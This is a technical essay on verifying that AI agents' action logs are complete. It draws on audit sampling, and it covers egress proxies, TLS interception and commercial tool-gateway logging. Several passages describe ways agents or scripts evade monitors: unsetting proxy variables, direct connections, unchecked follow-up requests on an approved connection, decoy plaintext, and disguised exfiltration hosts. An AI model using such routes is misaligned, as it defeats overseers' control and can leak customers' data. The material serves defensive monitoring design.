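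A cut-off test checks whether transactions are recorded in the right year. The auditor takes the last few delivery notes before midnight on 31 December and the first few after it, and checks which year the company recorded each one in. This separates late entries from missing ones. The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, also advises auditors to consider when information is available, because a company may later overwrite electronic files.

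### What a sample of 60 can show

Auditors seldom check everything. If a share p of the entries in a large log is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n entries contains no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if at least 5% of the entries were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 60 entries can put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound.

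The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a control might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less. A sample of 60 items with no exceptions only just meets that, because it gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A single exception would raise that upper bound to nearly 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 items with no exceptions, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

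All these bounds apply only to the population that the auditor sampled. Under the Australian standard, the purpose of a sample is to draw conclusions about "the population from which the sample is selected", and the AUASB requires that every item in that population have a chance of selection. A refund that nobody logged can't be selected from the log, so the bounds don't cover it.

Suppose an agent made 10,000 refunds and its harness logged 9,000 of them. An auditor draws 60 entries from the log and finds all of them in the payment company's ledger. This is good evidence of occurrence, meaning that the logged refunds happened, but the result would have been the same if the harness had logged only 5,000. Even checking all 9,000 entries wouldn't reveal the 1,000 missing refunds. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, because a procedure that doesn't fit its purpose can fail even when the auditor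 applies it to every item.

If the auditor instead draws 60 refunds from the payment company's ledger and looks for them in the log, about six will be missing. The probability that none is missing is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Unlike the other test, this one can detect refunds missing from the log, and it takes no more work.

### The debts that NMC Health did not report

NMC Health was a hospital operator in the United Arab Emirates with shares listed in London. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial markets, publicly censured it for market abuse, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how it hid most of its debt. NMC's treasury department kept spreadsheets that labelled each loan "Showing" or "Non-Showing", and only the loans labelled "Showing" went into the published accounts. These were the figures for the end of 2018, in billions of US dollars:

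| Type of debt | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Term loans | 1.04 | 3.71 |
| Short-term borrowing | 0.17 | 1.41 |
| Convertible bonds and sukuk (an Islamic equivalent of bonds) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Total | 1.99 | 5.91 |

The bonds and sukuk were the only category of debt with nothing missing, probably because outside investors held them and would have noticed an omission. In February 2019, NMC gave its auditors a spreadsheet with a detailed breakdown of the accounts. It included only the reported debts.

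In December 2019 Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting that NMC's share price would fall, published a report in which it questioned the company's cash, profits and debt. NMC called the allegations false but commissioned an independent review. The reviewers set out to reconcile the company's cash and debt, and in February 2020 NMC announced that they had found possible discrepancies between its bank statements and its ledger. Two weeks later it disclosed more than 2.7 billion dollars of borrowing that its board had not known about or approved.

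Why the audit missed this is still in dispute. The FCA's findings are against NMC, not its auditor, EY. NMC's administrators sued EY for more than £2 billion. They alleged that EY hadn't secured proper access to the company's books (Tahir, *Auditor EY sued for $2.6 billion in damages by UAE's NMC Health*, 2025) or scrutinised the general ledger (Accountancy Age, *EY faces £2bn lawsuit over “extremely serious” audit failings at NMC Health*, 2025). Their lawyers also quoted a provisional report in which the UK's accounting watchdog accused EY of a complete lack of scepticism (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Watchdog Slammed EY’s NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say*, 2025). EY denied negligence and blamed the fraud on NMC's senior staff.

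The two sides settled for £105.5 million after the trial but before any judgment, and Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026) reports that EY admitted no liability. *NMC Health v EY* (Bubb Humfryes, 2026) points out that the lack of a judgment left open how sophisticated a fraud has to be before an auditor is no longer to blame for missing it.

The loans NMC reported were real, so an auditor could have confirmed each one with its lender and found nothing wrong. But NMC was also making payments on loans it had hidden. Bank statements for all its accounts, obtained directly from the banks, would probably have included payments to lenders that weren't on the auditors' list.

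### The same procedures applied to an agent's log

Most of these procedures have a fairly close counterpart for agents. A bank statement corresponds to a record that the model provider or a tool server keeps for itself, and a delivery note corresponds to an effect in the target system, such as a changed order or a delivered email.

| Audit procedure | Counterpart for an agent's log | What it can miss |
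|---|---|---|
| Trace delivery notes into the sales ledger | Start from changed orders or delivered emails and look for each in the log | Actions that leave no lasting effect |
| Look for gaps in prenumbered documents | Look for gaps in the numbers that the gateway or tool server assigns | Requests that never reach the component that assigns the numbers |
| Compare control totals | Compare the tool server's daily count and value of refunds with the log's | Errors that cancel out |
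| Reconcile the books with the bank statement | Reconcile the log with the payment company's ledger or the model provider's record | Activity at companies the auditor doesn't know about |
| Ask third parties for confirmation | Ask each service directly for everything it did for the shop's accounts | Services that nobody asks, or that don't reply |
| Search later payments for unrecorded liabilities | Search later bills, complaints and change histories for actions with no entry | Actions that nobody notices or charges for |
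| Test cut-off | Check the entries on either side of midnight by one agreed clock | Actions well inside the period |

The shop runs the gateway, so an outside auditor would treat the gateway's log as information the shop produced, and would have to test its completeness or the controls over it. The PCAOB considers such information more reliable when those controls work well, but it generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above evidence that comes only from inside the company being audited. The payment company's ledger is therefore better evidence than the log.

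How the ledger reaches the auditor also matters, because if the team that runs the agent downloads it and passes on a spreadsheet, the team could have removed rows. When a company gives the auditor electronic information that it received from an outside source, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out how the company received and handled the information, and then either check it for changes or test the controls over it. It is simpler for the auditor to download the ledger directly from the payment company's website.

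### Counterparties, shared accounts and materiality

The comparison with accounting works best for refunds, because someone else has a stake in each one. A customer who doesn't receive a refund complains, and the payment company has to balance its own books. Many agent actions have no such counterparty. When an agent overwrites a file on its own machine, no outside party produces a record that an auditor could check. If a script posts data to a public website, the site may keep a log, but its owner has no particular reason to answer questions from the shop's auditor.

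The auditor could check for changes to files by comparing copies of the disk from before and after the period, much like a stock count. But this shows only the net result, so if the agent changed a customer's address and later changed it back, the two copies would match.

Accountants also use double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in at least two accounts. As Masomo Msingi explains, an error on one side produces an error on the other, so when auditors test debts for understatement, they also indirectly test the matching entries. The profession often reserves the term "directional testing" for this method. An agent's log normally has only one entry for each action, so there is no matching entry to check it against. Even double entry doesn't reveal an omission if someone leaves out both sides of a transaction.

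Zhao proposes that each deployment name a second writer to record every class of consequential action, and that the two records be compared routinely. Someone has to arrange this before the agent starts work, because an auditor can't later obtain a record that nobody kept. A financial auditor can request last March's bank statement at the end of the year because the bank kept its own record at the time.

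Shared accounts cause less trouble in a financial audit than in an audit of an agent. Occurrence requires only that a transaction belong to the company. If an employee issues a refund through the agent's account, the shop still paid it, and the accounts are correct. But someone checking the agent's log needs to know who issued the refund, and the payment company's confirmation may not show that, just as the mail gateway couldn't show who sent the fourth email.

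Materiality is a poorer fit. Financial auditors look only for errors large enough to matter to someone reading the accounts, and they accept evidence that is "persuasive rather than conclusive", according to ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a chapter of a manual from Kenya's accountancy institute. In a PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate errors of 50,000 dollars in an account of 1 million. If a sample points to errors of about 10,000 dollars, the auditor may be reasonably assured that the true figure is within the limit. This is looser than Zhao's standard for supporting a claim.

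A shop could sensibly apply the looser standard to small refunds, because a few missing ones would cost it little. That standard wouldn't be sensible for an agent that can delete the customer database or email it to a stranger, because a single action does all the harm and has no dollar amount to mark it as large. If the agent sent 10,000 emails and one of them contained the database, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including that email.

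The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and its standard on evidence lists automation as one reason to test a whole population. Software can easily compare two complete logs, so there is little reason to sample when a second record exists. Sampling is still useful when a person has to judge each item, for example whether a log entry describes an email accurately. But an auditor who wants to examine every high-risk action first needs a list of those actions from a source other than the log under test, such as the mail server for emails with attachments or the database's own change history for deletions.

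## What proxies, decrypted traffic and flow records capture in tests

The shop can't count on the lookup site for a record of the script's request, but it can record what leaves its own network, usually at an egress proxy. The value of that record depends on whether all outgoing traffic goes through the proxy and how much of each connection the proxy can read.

### Forcing traffic through one exit

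Most programs use a proxy if its address is in an environment variable, a setting they read when they start. This is easy to set up, but a program can ignore the variable. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, points out that the model can also see the variable and unset it. In *Connection Escrow*, Gopalakrishna (2026) gave an agent the address of a proxy that refused every request, then had the agent contact a forbidden service in two ways. An ordinary web library went to the proxy and was refused. A direct connection bypassed the proxy and delivered the data, so the proxy could have logged only the failed attempt.

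To force traffic through the proxy, the operator has to remove every other way out. One method on Linux is a network namespace, which gives a group of programs their own network connections. A new namespace has no link to the outside, so the operator adds one that leads only to the proxy. A script that ignores the proxy setting then cannot connect to the outside. Another method is a default-deny firewall, which blocks every connection except those to listed destinations, in this case only the proxy.

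Either method can also handle name lookups. If a program gives the proxy a host name and the proxy finds the address, the agent's machine doesn't need a name server. The proxy should check its rules before it looks up the name, because the lookup itself could carry information out.

The proxy needs its own list of permitted sites. Narasimha recommends writing these rules with host names, because services change their IP addresses. But a rule that checks only the host name can allow too much. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training environments in which agents may download published packages for the programming language Go. The public site that serves them also serves later versions of the code the agent is supposed to fix. The proxy therefore checks the path and method of each request as well as the host, and denies paths to those later versions.

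The rules may also be missing even where labels indicate that they apply. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service for running agents' code in sandboxes (isolated environments). In a live check, six pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) all reached the internet, although their labels marked outgoing traffic as denied. This happened because only a patched version of the software that created pods installed the rule.

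Trying to connect is better evidence that a restriction works. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, send probes before each run to confirm that every restriction is active, and they don't start the run if a probe fails. An operator could keep the results as evidence that traffic had to pass through the proxy. Probing only at the start isn't enough for a long session, because some systems, including *Avalon-M1*, let the rules change while a sandbox is running. The operator would have to log each change and probe again.

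Blocking traffic can also stop legitimate work. When Yan and colleagues checked 500 correct solutions to programming tasks, denying outgoing traffic changed the verdict on 11 of them. Davidovich and colleagues ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks under a strict security policy. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16 to 167 percent. That policy also restricted files and privileges, so the network rules may account for only part of the loss. An organization that mainly wants a record could force all traffic through the proxy but let the proxy forward most of it. *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that logs requests the rules would deny but lets them through.

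### Three records of the same request

The table gives an invented example of what three kinds of record would contain if the refund agent's script sent the customer's address to the lookup site at 14:05.

| Record | Contents | What an auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Flow record | At 14:05:12, 10.0.0.8 connected to 203.0.113.77 on port 443. It sent 900 bytes and received 5,200, in 20 packets. | Which site it contacted, if several share that address, and what it sent |
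| Proxy log of host names | At 14:05:12, 10.0.0.8 asked for a connection to `lookup.example`. | Which page it requested, how many requests it made, and what it sent |
| Decrypted request | At 14:05:12, 10.0.0.8 sent a POST request to `lookup.example/search` with the customer's name and address. The site replied with a page of results. | Why the script sent the address, and what the site did with it afterwards |

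The byte count in a flow record puts an upper limit on how much data could have left. A connection that sent 900 bytes didn't carry a two-gigabyte customer database, even if its contents are unknown. The count may be enough to rule out a large leak, but not a small one, since a customer's address fits easily within 900 bytes.

The proxy gets the host name from the program, either in its connection request or in an unencrypted field at the start of a TLS session. The name is usually correct. But if one server hosts several sites, a program may be able to name one of them in that field and ask for another inside the encrypted request.

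If the script sent 300 customers' addresses over one connection, the log of host names could have a single line, and only the decrypted record would have 300 entries. But decryption removes only the TLS layer, so if the script had encrypted the addresses itself before sending them, the proxy would record unreadable text.

### What packet sampling misses

A router on a busy network may build its flow records from a sample of packets, because examining every packet takes too much work. If it selects each packet at random with probability p, the chance that it misses every packet of an n-packet connection is

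(1 − p)ⁿ

If a router samples one in 1,000 packets, the chance that it misses all 20 of the script's packets is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so it would probably have no record of the connection.

| Packets in the connection | Missed at 1 in 1,000 | Missed at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | Almost never |

Sampling works well for measuring large transfers, but agents' requests are often small. If the script made 100 separate connections of 20 packets each, the router would record about two of them on average, with a 13.5% chance of recording none. Two flow records could therefore come from two connections or from a hundred, so an auditor can't reconcile them with a gateway's log. A missing record is almost no evidence that a connection didn't happen.

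An egress proxy doesn't need to sample, because it handles every connection itself. Sampling becomes a problem when the only network record comes from a router or a cloud provider, so an auditor who receives such a record should ask for the sampling rate.

### How a proxy decrypts traffic

A website proves its identity in TLS with a certificate, which a certificate authority has signed. Programs accept certificates from the authorities on a list of trusted ones. A proxy normally can't produce an acceptable certificate for someone else's site. TLS interception gets around this by changing the list, as Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*. For the shop's script, it would work as follows:

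1. The shop creates its own certificate authority and adds it to the list of trusted authorities on the agent's machine.
2. The script tries to start a TLS session with `lookup.example`, and the proxy answers in place of the site.
3. The proxy creates a certificate for `lookup.example`, signs it with the shop's authority and sends it to the script, which accepts it.
4. The proxy starts a second TLS session with the real site and should check the site's own certificate.
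5. The script sends its request through the first session. The proxy decrypts it, records it, and encrypts it again for the second session. The reply comes back the same way.

Some programs keep their own list of authorities, so they reject the substitute certificate until the operator adds the shop's authority to that list. Others pin a certificate, accepting only a particular key for a site. Durumeric and colleagues note that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the pin check if the certificate came from an authority that an administrator had installed. A program that enforces its pins without this exception will refuse to connect through the proxy. Interception also fails if the service requires the program to present its own certificate, unless the proxy has the matching private key.

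QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, also limits what a proxy can record. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) explains that a proxy out in the network captures only encrypted QUIC packets, so it can't read the request or detect whether the server accepted it. The paper's proxy avoids this by running on the same machine as the program and intercepting the traffic there. An operator can also block QUIC, since most software then falls back to ordinary TLS.

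When the proxy can't decrypt a connection, it must either refuse the connection or let it through unread. Operators often exempt particular sites from decryption so that the software keeps working. A claim about decrypted requests should list these exemptions, because the proxy has only a flow record or a host name for those sites.

Interception can work for nearly everything that reaches the proxy. In *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a privacy study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, every intercepted connection accepted the proxy's certificate, and the proxy decrypted requests to all 336 hosts. Errors affected 201 flows, 165 of them because of temporary failures on the local connection to the proxy. But these results come from the proxy's own captures, which would not include any connection that bypassed the proxy.

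### How common interception is, and what it costs

Durumeric and colleagues measured interception from the websites' side. Each request includes the browser's name, and each browser starts a TLS session in a characteristic way. If the name given is Firefox but the session didn't start the way Firefox starts one, something between the browser and the website has probably intercepted it. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections and found interception in 4.0% of those to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a set of shopping sites, and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites.

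*Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a university's traffic from September 2020 to August 2021. It compared certificate issuers with public certificate logs and identified 80 issuers that carried out interception. They accounted for 42.75 million connections, about 95% of which involved security and network companies. The researchers identified interception mainly to separate it from the certificates they wanted to study, so their figures don't give a rate to compare with the 2017 rates. Neither study looked at agents, but both found that organisations already intercept a lot of ordinary traffic.

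Interception can make connections less secure because the program has to rely on the proxy to check the site's real certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found that 62% of the connections that went through network devices became less secure, and that 58% had severe weaknesses that could let an attacker intercept them later. With default settings, eleven of the twelve corporate devices they tested exposed connections to known attacks. They ran these tests in early 2016, so the results may not hold for current products. The proxy still belongs in the trusted computing base, because it can read passwords as they pass and anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate almost any website to the agent's machine.

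Decrypting traffic also reduces privacy. *User Attitudes Toward the Inspection of Encrypted Traffic* (2015) points out that people whose traffic a proxy decrypts still see a lock icon in the browser and may not realise that anyone is reading it. If the shop intercepts only the agent's traffic, the log will exclude employees' browsing but still contain customers' names, addresses and messages. The shop could instead store a fingerprint of each request's contents. An auditor could then check whether a request matched known content, such as a particular file, but could not read an unfamiliar request.

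### Judging each request at the proxy

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combines a forced route with interception to stop coding agents from doing harm. When a tool makes a relevant system call, the kernel pauses the call until AgentBouncer decides whether to allow it. The system call for a network connection contains only an address and a port, so AgentBouncer allows connections only within the machine or to its proxy. The proxy decrypts each web request and passes on its method, full URL and contents for a decision.

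AgentBouncer settles most cases with preset rules and earlier decisions, and uses a language model to judge the rest. It made an average of 28,167 decisions per ordinary task, counting file access and other system calls, and needed the model for only 7.8 of them. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost an extra $0.0036. About 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed.

In the main test, Joos and Pradel combined 340 attacks with ordinary programming tasks. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% without protection to 10.59%. In one attack, a script read a configuration file and sent it to a host called `sync.telemetry-collect.net`. That name could pass for a routine reporting service, but the request's contents showed that the script was sending out a security file.

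AgentSentinel, an existing monitor, can't see the web address or contents of a request. In tests, it judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. The two systems differ in other ways, so the missing information may not explain the whole gap, but the comparison is some of the best available evidence of what decryption adds.

These results don't measure how complete AgentBouncer's record is, because a successful attack may still be logged as allowed. Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a file. The content of the record also varies, because for connections that don't use web protocols the proxy may have only the host and port to record.

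### Reading text before the agent encrypts it

Gopalakrishna's system reads the contents of requests without a substitute certificate. A small program in the kernel catches each connection that a pod tries to open and redirects it to an interceptor on the same machine, before any packet leaves for the destination. The interceptor identifies the pod and the process, requests approval from a separate verifier, and releases the connection only if it receives a signed approval for that connection. If no answer arrives by a deadline (one second in the tests), the interceptor closes the connection. Each decision adds a receipt to a hash chain.

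To read encrypted traffic, a second kernel program copies the text just before the agent's TLS library encrypts it. The interceptor holds the encrypted data until a model has scored the text. The TLS session still runs from the agent to the real site, and the interceptor never has a key to it. The interceptor refuses to send encrypted data that has no matching text, so an agent that uses an unsupported TLS library loses its connection.

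The system passed all 36 of its security checks, which included forged approvals, reused approvals, child processes and a renamed program. Another test also checked completeness on a small scale. Six pods opened 600 connections, and the interceptor held and released all of them. The typical delay was 4.3 milliseconds on one machine without a real network and 18 milliseconds in the six-pod test.

An earlier version checked only the first piece of encrypted data on each connection, so an agent could send a harmless request and then send something like a card number unchecked over the same connection. This worked with all three kinds of TLS library that Gopalakrishna tried. The later version checks every write and stopped the second request each time. A proxy log with one entry per connection has the same weakness.

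Several gaps remain:

- The prototype doesn't cover IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, so an operator would have to block that traffic separately.
- It doesn't hold name lookups.
- It copies only the first 16 kibibytes of each write, so the end of a long message can go unread.
- A new pod may open its first connection before the kernel program is attached.
- Hostile code could pass harmless text to the library as a decoy while it sends something else.

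Gopalakrishna therefore recommends the content check only for an honest agent that may have received hostile instructions, and relies on the connection check against hostile code. One researcher built and tested the prototype on a single machine, using a simple placeholder for the model that scores requests, so its performance in a busy firm is unknown.

### From a connection to an agent's action

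If the forced route has no gaps and the recorder keeps every connection, the shop's auditor can establish that something left the agent's machine at 14:05 and which address received it. Linking that connection to a particular agent is harder if several agents share an address. Dong and colleagues note that one address in their data may likewise represent many machines, because the university's network translates internal addresses into shared ones.

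Separate credentials at the proxy can solve this. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, gives each agent its own proxy identity. Agents on the same machine can see each other's connection points, so every connection must also present a random token that belongs to one sandbox, which stops one agent from passing off its traffic as another's. When one harness serves several customers, the auditor still needs task identifiers to tell which customer the traffic belongs to.

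The proxy can't record actions that stay on the machine, such as deleting a customer file, because they produce no network traffic. Traffic also doesn't show why the agent sent a request. The agent may have sent the customer's address to the lookup site to check a postcode, or because a customer's message contained a hidden instruction to do so, and the decrypted request could be identical in both cases. To tell which happened, the auditor would need the conversation that led to the script. The harness log may contain that conversation, and the model provider may have kept it.

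## What deployed tool and API gateways record

A tool gateway can read requests without intercepting traffic, because the harness sends them to the gateway and the encrypted connection ends there. It could log every tool name, argument and result, but many commercial gateways leave out arguments by default, and some don't log tool calls until an administrator turns logging on. Most of the evidence about these gateways is product documentation, which describes intended behavior, so a customer would have to send test requests to find out what a gateway actually records.

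### A tool call at two gateways

Suppose the shop puts its refund tool behind AgentCore Gateway, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The harness sends an access token that identifies the caller along with its `tools/call` message. The gateway checks the token, finds the target that the tool belongs to, calls it and returns the result.

According to AWS's *AgentCore generated gateway observability data*, the gateway can log one entry when it starts processing a request and another when it finishes. In the samples, the first entry contains the whole request and the second contains the tool's answer, but neither identifies the caller, whose details are in CloudTrail, a separate log of requests to AWS services. The table compares the gateway's log with the sample CloudTrail entry in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*.

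| Field | Gateway's own log | CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments and result | Yes | Replaced with "REDACTED" |
| Details from the caller's token | No | Yes |
| Caller's network address and software | No | Yes |
| Request ID | Yes | Yes |
| IDs of the requests that followed downstream | No | Yes |

An auditor who wants to know which agent refunded order 1042 needs both logs, and would probably match them by request ID. The downstream IDs could help match the gateway's record with one the target keeps.

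AWS turns on neither log by default. The customer has to create a destination for the gateway's own log. CloudTrail costs extra and requires the customer to set up a trail by hand, as AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* explains. The guide warns that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of entries, and advises customers to consider how long they leave the setting on. This is sensible for controlling costs, but any hours with the setting off will be missing from the record.

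AWS also publishes a count of requests to the gateway, including failed ones, that customers can break down by tool. This count can serve as a control total for the log. If the count for the refund tool is 412 and the log has 409 start entries, three entries are missing.

Google's Agent Gateway covers more of an agent's traffic. The tutorial *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* describes an agent that answers questions using a public statistics service with two tools. The gateway relays everything the agent sends out, so its log includes requests to the language model as well as to the tool server. For an MCP call, the gateway reads the message body to find the tool's name, then checks a registry to see whether that tool can change or delete anything.

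The tutorial's policy allows the agent to search for statistics but not to retrieve them. When the agent tries to retrieve some, the gateway blocks the call and logs it as "DENIED". It then logs the same call again as "ALLOWED", with no status code. Google explains that this second entry records the connection closing. An auditor who counted the "ALLOWED" entries would include a call that never took effect, which is an error of occurrence rather than completeness.

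### Keeping the tool's password at the gateway

A gateway is much harder to bypass if it alone holds the key that the tool requires. Suppose the payment company accepts refund requests only with a secret key, and the only copy is in the shop's gateway. The harness has a different key, which works only at the gateway. When the harness requests a refund, the gateway checks the harness's key, adds the payment key and forwards the request. If a script sends the same request directly to the payment company, the company refuses it because the payment key is missing.

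Gateways don't always keep the key away from the agent. The one described in ngrok's *One URL and one key for all your MCP servers* (2026) does so in only one of its four modes.

| Mode | Who holds the tool's key | Would a direct call work? |
|---|---|---|
| No key needed | Nobody | Yes |
| One secret stored at the gateway | The gateway | Only with another copy of the secret |
| Headers forwarded from the client | The client, if the headers contain a key | Yes |
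| The client's own sign-in token passed through | The client | Yes |

The network won't necessarily stop a direct call either, because ngrok requires each tool server to have a public web address.

Old copies of the key are also a risk. ngrok's announcement describes a team whose developers each have keys for three tool servers in a configuration file. Adding a gateway doesn't cancel those keys, so the team has to revoke them and give new ones only to the gateway. Whoever administers the payment account can also create another key at any time. The shop should ask the payment company for a list of every key that was valid during the period, with dates.

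Moving the key to the gateway creates a different problem if the gateway doesn't check what each caller may do. An agent that may only look up orders could get a refund, because the payment company receives a valid key. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who has no right to the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, discusses this problem and recommends deciding whether to allow each tool call, rather than granting one broad permission at the start. It also finds that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards.

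In a mailing-list discussion of an internet standard for agents, Bu (2026) points out another advantage of using a separate component for keys. If hostile text misleads the part of an agent that plans, the component that uses the keys would still have its own, narrower rules to enforce.

Google's tutorial takes the other approach. The agent holds the key for the statistics service in an environment variable, and the platform forces the agent's traffic through the gateway. This works as long as the key stays on that platform, but if the agent passed it to a program elsewhere, that program could call the service without leaving an entry at the gateway. A firm can also use both methods, as Narasimha's Kubernetes design does, so a script that gets around the network rules still has no key.

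Whether an agent's traffic is forced through the gateway depends on how the customer deploys the agent. According to Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, the customer names a gateway when deploying an agent and can then query the agent's settings. If the query returns `null`, the agent isn't connected to the gateway. An organization can also set a policy that rejects any agent without an approved gateway, but the policy applies when someone creates or updates an agent, so an agent already running without a gateway would probably keep running. Agents created before 29 April 2026 can't use the gateway at all.

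According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, once an agent is connected, the gateway blocks unregistered tools and servers unless the customer chooses to allow them. This default also applies to Google's own logging services, so if the customer forgets to register them, the gateway may block the agent's own reports and leave a gap in the harness's record.

### Seven products compared

Three other vendors offer logs that leave out the arguments of tool calls. Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway for web services, logs MCP calls in a separate table. The table has columns for the tool, session, client software and authentication type, but none for the arguments or the user. Solace deliberately keeps arguments out of the audit log of Agent Mesh, its platform for running agents, according to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*. According to Zuplo's *Logging and OpenTelemetry*,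 the log of its MCP gateway never contains request bodies, but customers can choose to capture arguments and results in traces.

In Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which handles requests to models, the "audit logs" record only the creation, modification and deletion of gateways, according to Cloudflare's *Audit logs*. A separate setting controls whether the gateway collects request logs. A buyer who confirms that Cloudflare offers "audit logs" could therefore still end up with no record of any agent's requests.

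The table follows the vendors' documentation, and "not stated" means that the documents named here don't cover the point.

| Product | On by default | Arguments recorded | Identity recorded | If logging fails | Retention | Outside its view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Gateway | No | Yes, but redacted in CloudTrail | Token details, in CloudTrail | Not stated | Depends on the destination | Calls sent directly to a tool |
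| Google Agent Gateway | Requests apparently yes, traces no | Not among the listed fields | Access decisions have their own log | Not stated | Not stated | Agents created before 29 April 2026 |
| Azure API Management | No | Optional | Client software and session | Not stated, but entries are written after the fact | 31 days or 5 GB, extendable | Calls sent directly to a tool |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Yes | No | User and agent | Not stated | Depends on the destination | Calls made outside the platform |
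| Zuplo MCP Gateway | Yes, but export needs setting up | Only in traces, if turned on | User's ID | Not stated | Not stated | Calls sent directly to a tool |
| ngrok MCP Gateway | Yes | Only if turned on | Access key | Not stated | Not stated | Calls sent directly to a tool |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway, audit log | Yes | No | Person who changed the settings | Not stated | Not stated | All requests by agents |

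The column on failures is the most worrying, because none of these vendors states whether its product refuses requests it can't record or forwards them anyway. Microsoft comes closest by describing all logging in API Management, except for a debugging tool, as asynchronous. The gateway therefore doesn't wait for the log entry, so a refund could go through even if its entry were later lost. A buyer should ask the vendor what happens when logging fails, and then test it.

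A log that was complete when the gateway wrote it can also become incomplete as its entries expire. Azure's basic allowance is 31 days, so the entries for 3 March would be gone by early April, before most auditors would ask for them. Microsoft also notes that self-hosted gateways don't send these logs to Azure's monitoring service, so customers have to store them locally.

### Settings that leave gaps

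Whether Solace's log records anything depends on its settings. An administrator can turn logging off for any component, and the platform will still check permissions but record nothing. An agent without permission to issue refunds would still be refused, so nobody could tell from its behaviour that logging was off. An environment variable also overrides the configuration file, so an auditor who finds `enabled: true` in the file can't conclude that logging was on. The auditor should look for the line that the program writes at startup when logging is off.

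Solace's record of a tool call can be incomplete even with logging on. The platform writes one entry when it grants permission and another when the tool returns. It marks the first as a "debug" message, the lowest level of importance, and the audit log has no separate threshold for which messages to keep. Many systems discard debug messages to save space. If the shop's system does, and the agent's program crashes after sending a refund request but before getting the answer, the audit log may have no entry for the call.

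The second entry also comes from the agent's own task loop, so it is closer to a harness log than to a gateway log, as in the frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined. Solace does number its audit events, starting from 1 in each process, and gives each process a random identifier. Because the identifiers are random, a reader can't tell from them whether a whole process is missing.

Azure's gateway logs 100 percent of requests by default. Microsoft's *Tutorial* explains that administrators can lower this share or stop logging for particular services. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* recommends tracing only 1 percent or 0.1 percent of requests on busy systems. At 1 percent, a shop with 10,000 refunds would have traces for about 100. That is enough to find out why refunds are slow, but an auditor looking for missing refunds should use the request log.

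An auditor could use records of configuration changes to check whether anyone switched off request logging during March. Cloudflare's sample entry for a new gateway includes `collect_logs: true`, and its format has space for the old and new values. AWS also logs changes to gateways and their targets, and keeps these records for 90 days in a history that customers can't alter, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types*. That history doesn't include tool calls, but it can support a claim that the gateway's configuration stayed the same, which is part of the evidence for passage and recording.

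The shop could also compare the number of answered calls in the log with its ngrok bill. ngrok charges 10 dollars per million operations and counts each tool call that the server answers, even if the tool reports an error. Refused calls are free, but tool searches are billed, so the shop would have to allow for them. ngrok loses money if it undercounts, so it has a reason to keep the count complete. However, the bill and the log come from the same company, and neither includes calls that bypassed its gateway.

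Whether any of these logs is an independent record depends on who controls it. AWS, Google and ngrok run their gateways themselves, so the shop's agent team can't change the code that writes the entries. But the shop decides whether to turn on AWS's logs, and AWS delivers them to storage that the shop owns. An auditor who doubts the shop would want either storage that blocks deletions or a copy held elsewhere. With Solace, protection against changes depends entirely on where the customer stores the log.

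A record kept at the tool's end can be more independent than the gateway's. AWS runs an MCP server for its own cloud services, and its logging service, CloudTrail, records all actions by tools that require a sign-in. It would still record those actions if an agent skipped the shop's gateway and called the server directly.

### Full arguments or none

A log that records the full arguments of tool calls is itself sensitive. If an agent handles hospital appointments, its log would contain medical details. Anyone who stole the log would get much of the data the agent had handled, without breaking into the systems it used. A firm may also have to find and delete a customer's data in the log when the customer asks.

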